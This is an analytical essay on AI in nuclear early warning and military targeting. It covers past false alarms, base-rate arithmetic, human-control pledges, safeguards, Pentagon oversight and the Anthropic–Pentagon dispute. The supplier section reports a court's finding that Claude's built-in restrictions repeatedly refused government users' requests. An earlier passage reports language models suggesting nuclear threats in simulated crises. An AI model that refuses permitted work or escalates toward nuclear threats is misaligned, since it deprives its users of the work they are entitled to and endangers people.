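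The Soviet Union introduced a system called Perimeter in the 1980s, and Russia inherited it. Former Soviet officers and designers have said that it could pass launch authority to a crew in a deep bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. Perimeter shows that a state was willing to automate part of the launch process, but the system followed fixed rules, and it is not publicly known whether the present version uses machine learning.

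China is building an early-warning system with Russian help, and the Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Chinese officers write a good deal about AI in conventional command, but how far this extends to nuclear forces is conjecture. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Russian and Chinese militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. The public evidence for this is fairly good for the United States and thin for Russia and China.

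### How often warnings were false

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes in unusual detail how missile warning worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two methods relied on different physics, one could check the other. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less.

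The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so other sources of heat also set them off. Officers discussed doubtful signals in a "missile display conference". If the commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
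|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore examined a possible threat about every four days. The four cases that went to a threat assessment each had a different cause. In October 1979, an old rocket body falling from orbit looked like a missile on radar. In November, test data entered a live computer. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one of them at first seemed able to reach the United States. In June, a computer chip failed. A model trained on the first three cases would have had no example of a chip failure.

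### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a huge Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a technician had mistakenly loaded a tape with a training scenario. The warning then spread as designed. *False Alarm*, a declassified memo to the president, explains that the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

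Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. But according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack by 1,400 missiles was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though different headquarters may have reached different conclusions.

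The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Officers phoned NORAD, which had seen nothing. Bomber crews started their engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

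NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and different recipients got different numbers. NORAD's staff could not see what their computer was sending.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Three days later, when NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, the false warnings came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

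The senators denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. GAO, the US government's audit office, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both judgements are plausible. The officers correctly concluded that the warnings were false, but engines starting at bomber bases could have alarmed Soviet observers, whose response might have made a false warning look true.

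The repairs were simple. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, gave the test message a different format and added a screen that showed its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with known faults, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of later testimony to Congress, notes that false events were still occurring.

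### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radars. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile motors.

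Petrov also said that he had not been certain. Radars could not have detected missiles so early in their flight, so the lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. His superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and they might have waited for the radars, so popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war single-handedly may overstate his role. The alarm was still dangerous, because it came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad.

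On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from a US submarine. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, intended to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Within minutes, radar tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin and his advisers took the threat.

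### Would AI have known better?

| Alarm | Cause | What made people doubt it | Would an AI system have had this information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data in a live computer | Satellites did not confirm any missiles | Yes, if it received the original sensor data |
| June 1980 | Faulty chip | No sensor detections, odd numbers, conflicting screens | Yes, if it could compare sensors and screens |
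| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Too few missiles, a new and untrusted system, no radar confirmation | Only partly |
| January 1995 | Research rocket | The track led away from Russia | Yes for the track, but the Norwegian notice only if someone had entered it |

In both NORAD cases, a short program that compared the warning with the original sensor data would have been enough to catch the false alarm. But an AI system connected only to NORAD's processed data could have made the 1979 alarm worse. Training scenarios are meant to look like attacks, so software that looks for the expected pattern of an attack would probably have given this one a high score.

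Petrov's case is the hardest for AI decision support. A model trained on earlier satellite data might never have seen that combination of sun, cloud and orbit, which would be a clear case of distribution shift. Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the warning was his belief about how the United States would start a nuclear war, which was not in the satellite data.

Engineers could write that belief into software as a rule that a five-missile attack is implausible, but the rule could go out of date. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, on the US interest in "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use. A Russian or Chinese officer who knew of such plans would have less reason to dismiss a warning of five missiles. Because Petrov's story is well known, a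 language model could easily repeat his argument without being able to tell whether it still applied.

The 1995 alarm is the best argument for using AI in nuclear warning. Software that reads diplomatic notices could match a planned Norwegian launch to a radar track in seconds. However, someone would still have to send the notice to the right system, and that step failed in 1995 and, in another form, at Minab.

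These cases cannot show how reliably people catch false warnings. If people had a 50% chance of rejecting each of the four warnings, they would reject all four one time in 16. The record is also biased, because a false warning that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Nobody knows whether the same officers would have believed a true warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

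### How likely is a warning to be real?

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system raises one serious false alarm a decade, that a real attack happens once in a thousand years, and that the system never misses an attack. Over a thousand years there would be 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have a 1 in 101 chance of being real, or about 1%. Better software would help, but an alarm by itself would still not be trustworthy. If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms and no real ones, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

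Nobody knows the true rate of attack, and it changes over time. An attack is more likely in a crisis than on a quiet day, so by Bayes' rule an alarm during a crisis is more likely to be real. The table holds the rate of false alarms at one a decade and varies only the chance of an attack in a given week.

| Chance of an attack that week | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 52,000 (once in a thousand years) | 1% |
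| 1 in 1,000 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |

The sensors and the alarm are identical in all three rows. If a misleading intelligence summary makes leaders think the chance of an attack this week is 1 in 100, they could reasonably treat a false alarm as probably real. Software that summarizes intelligence can therefore make a false alarm much more dangerous, even if it has no connection to the warning system.

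A state can make it much more likely that an alarm is real by requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor. If only one in 1,000 false satellite alarms also produced a false radar track, the thousand years would contain one real confirmed alarm and 0.1 false ones, so about 91% of confirmed alarms would be real. That improvement disappears if the same program processes both signals and a single fault can corrupt both.

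### No attacks to learn from

No country has ever detected an incoming nuclear missile attack, so there are no real examples to train or test a model on. There are plenty of examples of other launches, including missile tests, space rockets and the conventional missiles fired in recent wars. Software can learn from these to recognise a missile, and can use physics to predict where the missile will land. But it cannot learn from them to tell whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war. If a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the heat of its motor does not show which one it is carrying.

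Developers can simulate attacks, but then the model learns the kind of attack they expect. It may do well on that kind and miss one that an enemy has designed to look different. It would resemble the weather model trained without strong storms, except that engineers could not later check it against a real attack.

Even the false alarm rate is hard to measure when it is low. If false alarms occur at random, a system would have to run for about 300 years without one before its operators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one a century. Engineers can shorten the test by replaying decades of stored sensor data, but those data contain only the clouds, rockets and equipment faults that the sensors have already recorded.

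### Disaster without a machine launching anything

Even if only people can decide to launch nuclear weapons, a leader who believes a false warning could order a launch. This danger is greatest for states that plan to launch their land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, received a warning that a submarine had apparently launched a missile off Oregon. The alarm was false, but Odom recalled wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

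Nobody could examine in four or five minutes how an AI system had combined thousands of signals. A leader would see a conclusion, a confidence score and perhaps a list of responses. The Arms Control Association worries that such a list could leave out creative solutions a person might think of. This omission would matter especially if the software tended to suggest nuclear threats, as language models did in some simulated crises. A human adviser under the same pressure can also be wrong, but the leader can ask how sure the adviser is and what they have not had time to check.

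Retired general Jack Shanahan thinks the greatest danger may lie outside the launch system. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argues that AI may change what commanders believe and how quickly they act, partly through conventional systems that supply much of their information.

Suppose software examines satellite images during a war between two nuclear powers. It correctly detects the enemy's missile launchers leaving their base, which they do every autumn for an exercise. A second program has no record of the exercise and labels the movement "dispersal for attack". A language model includes that label in the morning summary, and leaders think an attack this week is quite likely. If a sensor then wrongly reports a reflection as a launch, the leaders may believe the false warning.

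Conventional targeting can cause the same problem. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a detector that correctly labels its launcher cannot identify which type is on board. An army that destroys several launchers as conventional targets may appear to be starting an attack on China's nuclear forces. Agahi cites the Minab strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. A record as old as the one for Minab could still list a base as conventional years after nuclear weapons arrived there.

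The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows that nuclear powers may strike near each other's nuclear command sites, whatever software they use. Perry World House notes that India's air strikes reached deep into Pakistan. One of the air bases they hit is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan had to judge whether that strike was a warning, was unrelated to the headquarters, or was the start of a more serious attack.

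### Fear of losing the power to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could destroy the attacker in return. States protect them by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers on land. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could help an enemy find these weapons. Their owner may then feel pressure to use them before losing them.

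Finding most of the weapons would not be enough for a safe attack. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each. On average, ten would survive. Even if the chance were 99% for each, and the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance for each launcher. The launchers would also move during the attack, and the country would use decoys that the attacker's software had never seen.

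This makes a successful disarming attack unlikely against a large, well-hidden force, though a small one is more vulnerable. But a country may still fear such an attack, because it cannot test the enemy's software. If China believes that US tracking is far better than it is, it may build more missiles, spread them out early in a crisis or prepare to launch on warning. It would then be more exposed to false alarms, even if the tracking software was mediocre. Missile defence increases this fear, because an attacker might hope to shoot down the few missiles that survived. Perry World House lists the planned US "Golden Dome" defences and France's plan to enlarge its nuclear arsenal among the signs that states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

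An attacker can make the opposite mistake by judging software good enough for a first strike because it tracked launchers well in peacetime exercises, although no one has tested it against an army hiding in a real war. Peacetime tests would be a poor guide to wartime performance, just as tests in clear weather are a poor guide to how well a detector works in snow.

Better surveillance can also calm fears. If it reliably shows that an adversary's bombers are on the ground and its submarines are in port, leaders have less reason to believe a sudden warning of attack. The benefit depends on people trusting reassuring reports as readily as alarming ones.

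### The case for AI in early warning

According to Agahi, AI in warning systems could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and combine the result with other data. It could also monitor the sensors for odd readings that suggest a fault. Monitoring sensors is probably the most suitable use, because they produce data all day, engineers can often establish afterwards whether a part was broken, and most mistakes come to light long before a crisis.

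Sorting routine signals is also a promising use of AI. The 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months would have made useful labelled examples, because officers soon knew that none of them was an attack. Time reports that Harold Brown, then defence secretary, told President Carter in 1980 that automated warning would sometimes mislead, but that nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data. Software that identified the ambiguity sooner would make such a step easier to avoid.

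AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need eight minutes to assess the warning, and the launch order needs five minutes to reach the crews. That leaves the leader 17 minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment to three minutes, the leader would have 22. A gain of several minutes would be very valuable if people used it to phone the other government or wait for radar data.

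If AI speeds up nuclear warning by five minutes, leaders might decide sooner rather than deliberate longer. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because slow human channels such as diplomacy restrain both sides. The time saved is therefore a convincing benefit only if a government also decides how to use it.

Those thousands of routine signals gave crews practice in doubting their screens, and filtering takes that practice away. If software removes nearly all of these signals, an officer may go through a whole career without seeing a false warning. When one does get through, the officer will have reason to trust it, because the filter has always been right before. Crews could practise on exercises instead, but exercise material can itself cause a false warning, as the 1979 scenario did.

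A filter can also reject a warning of a real attack, and how much this matters depends on a country's forces. A state with well-hidden submarines could still retaliate after a missed warning, so it can accept a strict filter. A state that relies on a few vulnerable missiles would want a filter that lets almost every warning through, and so would gain the least protection from false alarms.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. A tool that shows fault detection and judgements about an enemy's intentions in one display would make it hard for users to tell which parts are based on good data.

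### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. Shanahan calls it an important starting point, but it was a political statement that defined no terms and included no means of checking compliance.

The US defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration had gone further and promised a human role in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. That wording could cover some decision support, but it did not specify what the person had to check, and a later administration can replace a policy review.

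The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in 2024 and one on AI in nuclear command in 2025. Neither binds states, and the United States and Russia voted against the second.

Donald Trump and Xi have since made a broader but vaguer promise. In September 2026 they agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

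His account did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Taken literally, the agreement could apply to far more than the 2024 statement did. But "involved" is a weak requirement, which an officer could meet by approving an AI recommendation after 20 seconds.

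Perry World House wrote in November that governments find it fairly easy to disown the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. They may have a reason to keep the option. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who has handed the response to a machine cannot easily back down, so an enemy may take the threat more seriously. Handing over the response would also be extremely dangerous, because a false alarm could set it off with nobody able to stop it.

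Other agreements offer little support. New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and this year's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House still thinks AI may be one of the more promising subjects for cooperation, because both the United States and China worry about it. It also argues that armed forces adopt technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years.

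The promises mostly concern the last step, the decision to use a weapon. AI could still classify the signals, estimate the chance of an attack, write the summary and rank the responses. If a president had four minutes, read one page of this output and chose the first option, the 2024 statement would be satisfied even if the whole page was wrong, because a person made the decision.

The promises are still valuable because they would rule out a fully automatic response to a false alarm and preserve the chance that somebody will doubt the warning, as Petrov did. But a person needs information from outside the faulty system to use that chance, and none of these promises requires anyone to provide it. The Arms Control Association likewise calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or how to hold one another to account.

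A promise about decision support would be much harder to write. Governments would have to agree which software counts as decision support, since a weather forecast or a translated message can also influence a nuclear decision. To prove they were keeping the promise, they might have to reveal how their warning systems work, and an enemy could use that knowledge to deceive or disable those systems.

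## Rules and safeguards, and the evidence that they work

Faults such as an outdated record or a model that cannot recognise tanks in snow each need their own remedy, and a promise of human control does not fix them. Experts have proposed many remedies, from expiry dates on records to exams for operators. Hardly anyone has tested whether these prevent wrong decisions in war, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, welfare offices and accidents.

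### Keeping old and false records out

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard against stale data, and US military intelligence reportedly had one. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. By his account, records went years without review and analysts repeatedly warned their superiors, but leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one person's testimony, but it is consistent with the Minab entry staying wrong for years.

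Some errors would remain even if everyone obeyed such a rule. If 3% of buildings change use each year, a record has a 9% chance of being wrong after three years and a 14% chance after five. The analyst spoke of hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Rechecking 300,000 sites every five years would mean 60,000 checks a year. If each check took an hour, which is a guess, the work would require about 33 full-time staff, and the Pentagon could afford several times that many.

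Software could enforce the expiry date by keeping an expired record off a strike list until someone rechecks it. This should work better than a general warning, which commanders reportedly bypassed before the war with Iran. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a rare randomised trial of a similar block in medicine, where software stopped orders for a risky combination of an antibiotic and a blood thinner. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. An enforced expiry date would probably have a similar drawback, since many of the records it held back would be correct.

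Linking databases would have helped at Minab, where an analyst's correction was stored in a tool that wasn't connected to the target list. But links spread errors as easily as corrections, so each entry needs to keep its source and date as it moves between databases. Nobody appears to have tested how much this improves targeting decisions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep both logs and a readable trace of the model's reasoning. A log of the records the software used is probably more valuable than the trace, because a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

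The inconsistency checks that Palantir reportedly added to Maven after the Minab strike address the right problem, but the public does not know how many outdated records they miss or how often they flag accurate ones. The Pentagon could estimate how many they miss by adding 200 outdated entries to a copy of the target database and counting how many the software flags. Even if it flagged 180, staff might overlook the other 20 because they assumed every unflagged record was safe, as some reportedly did before the strike.

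### Keeping a model inside its domain

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a system, and that units regularly renew their certification to use it. For example, a written limit might let staff use a detector to sort video but not to declare a street empty. CSET also wants each unit to have an officer who records and reports AI errors, as units already do with other accidents. These proposals are sensible, but no trial has tested them. Written limits also depend on somebody noticing that conditions have changed, as soldiers did in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

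Testing under field conditions has the best record of any safeguard here. It exposed the remaining biases in Amsterdam's model and showed that the same sepsis software needs different alert thresholds at different hospitals.

The rarer the errors, the more cases a useful test needs. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. A team could collect 300 vehicle images within the 30 days that the Pentagon allows for deploying new commercial models. It would need another 300 images to test the model in snow, and would have to rerun the tests for the next version. No team could collect 300 comparable cases to test predictions about an adversary's intentions in a nuclear crisis.

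Software can also compare each new input with its training data and warn the user if the input looks unfamiliar. The experiment with FourCastNet, the weather model trained without strong tropical storms, shows why this is difficult. A warning triggered by air pressure lower than any in the training data would have missed the Category 5 cyclones, because the data included winter storms with pressures just as low. A warning based only on tropical pressures would have caught a cyclone that was already strong, but it would have missed a weak one about to strengthen, because the input looked ordinary and only the outcome was new to the model.

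Developers can also let a system decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 images, and its developers set it to pass the 200 images with the lowest confidence scores to a person. If the scores are informative, those 200 might contain 60 of the mistakes. The other 800 would then contain 40, so the error rate on the images the classifier still labels would fall from 10% to 5%. If the scores are meaningless, the 200 images would contain only about 20 mistakes. The error rate would stay at 10%, and staff would have 200 more images to examine. Confidence scores that work well in clear weather may become unreliable in snow, as may the labels, so testers need to check both in snow.

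### Helping people read the output

Training is the most common recommendation for preventing misreading, but the experiments on doctors and cadets do not show how much it helps. CSET proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam. Such an exam could directly measure how well operators judge recommendations by giving each operator 50 of them, ten of them wrong, and counting the wrong ones they accept and the right ones they reject. An army that saved the scores could see whether its courses improve them.

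Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, found too little evidence that two checks prevent more errors than one. One likely reason is that the second nurse often already knows the first one's answer. A second reviewer of a target would be more useful if they gave their own judgement before seeing anyone else's and had a source that the first reviewer lacked.

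There is no good evidence on minimum review times. A ten-minute minimum would rule out the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described. It might not have slowed the attack on Iran, since 20 reviewers working 12 hours each could still approve 1,440 targets a day. A reviewer could also spend those ten minutes studying an image that is seven years out of date. Requiring someone to consult a recent, independent source would address that problem more directly.

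### What the rules cover

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out and prioritises possible targets for its operator, but does not cover software that does the same job on a separate platform such as Maven.

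One proposal would extend the directive so that one named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. It would also require legal reviews, which armed forces already carry out for new weapons. Naming one person would make it clear who must answer for an error, but that person would still need better information to prevent one.

The law of war applies no matter what software an army uses. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own manual also requires feasible precautions. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast software will change what commanders consider feasible. If striking 1,000 targets a day becomes normal, spending an hour checking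 each one may start to look unreasonable. But software can also make more checks feasible. When a computer can compare a target with a public map in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that there was no time to check.

International declarations come closer to identifying the faults, but they are not binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its definition of military AI includes decision support. Under it, states should give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use, and train personnel to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration does not provide for inspections, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

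The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have produced similar requests. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 states supported a blueprint that called for keeping people responsible for AI's use and guarding against faulty data and overreliance. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

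The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" civilian systems, including many that help decide who receives public benefits. Suppliers will have to test these systems, state their accuracy and limits, and design them so that the people overseeing them can resist automation bias. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to know whether they work. The act would probably not cover Robodebt, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people.

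### Who checks the Pentagon's systems

The Pentagon has had principles for military AI since 2020 and a detailed plan for applying them, called Responsible AI, since 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, describes the plan's 64 lines of effort and finds problems with staffing and coordination. As of February, the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

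By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in post. These staff don't have to check every use, because the armed services and defence agencies apply the guidance themselves. That makes coordination important, but Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council responsible for it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems they could have handled better together. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs.

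GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, and the respondents' uncertainty does not prove that monitoring was absent. But organisations need continuous monitoring to learn when a model is operating outside its suitable domain, so the people responsible for a system should know whether it happens.

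The office also lost rank in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Until then, it had reported directly to the deputy secretary. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy redefined Responsible AI to include using models without supplier restrictions on lawful military uses.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The defence act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before that framework is ready. Civilian agencies have gaps too, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to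 collect what they learn from buying AI and apply it to later purchases.

### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier may know more than its customers about where a model fails, and can try to restrict the model's use by contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested such limits. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

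Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This is a claim about Claude's suitable domain. On surveillance, Anthropic said that the people who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Tests could help settle the concern about excess collection, which is also about reliability, but whether the law is adequate is a political question.

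The Pentagon objected mainly that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon phone the company in real time to request exceptions. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, without a "private veto" for suppliers.

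On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Two courts have since ruled on the designation under different laws. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the appeals court's ruling.

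| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no good basis for expecting sabotage | The Pentagon had ample support for seeing Claude's continued use as a security risk |

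The evidence for possible sabotage looks weak. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its terms. The appeals court gave a better reason for concern, that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Before an operation, an officer needs to know which requests a model will refuse. Testing can reveal many of these refusals, and the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model before approving it.

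On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If so, other suppliers may hesitate to say that their models are unfit for a task.

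The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said in September that the transition was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. He called relying on a single model a mistake because any supplier can fall behind, which is a good reason to have several. As evidence that the change had gone well, he said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he gave no error rates.

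The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide on lawful operations. But software can be too unreliable for a lawful operation, and the phrase "all lawful uses" does not address that problem. Anthropic's two limits would not have addressed most of it either. They let the Pentagon use Claude to summarise intelligence or help rank targets for a person to approve, so they would not have prevented a strike based on an outdated record.

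### What safeguards cost

Commanders can reasonably object that checks take time, which an enemy may use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. If there were five stages and each review took five minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 25,000 minutes, or one 12-hour shift for about 35 people. Woodcock and Dorsey reply that the delay gives people room to doubt and verify, but people can still die during that delay when an enemy gun is firing.

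Some safeguards take far more time than others. Staff can recheck old records and test models in peacetime, so this work takes no time from an officer in battle. They can also start with the riskiest cases. Suppose 40 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and 30 of those are among the 200 that nobody has reviewed for five years. At half an hour each, checking the 200 would take 100 staff hours and could find three-quarters of the errors, while checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours. Air defence crews may have only seconds to act, so most of the protection has to come from earlier work, such as fitting the classification rules to the threat.

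Rivals may not adopt the same safeguards, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had. But many safeguards benefit an army even if its rivals don't adopt them. Better checks on the Patriot missile system would have protected allied pilots whatever Iraq did. Reliable tools may also spread faster. According to GAO, the Pentagon expected in its 2022 plan that trustworthy AI would overcome users' hesitation. Troops in Somalia disconnected an early version of Maven that they found useless.

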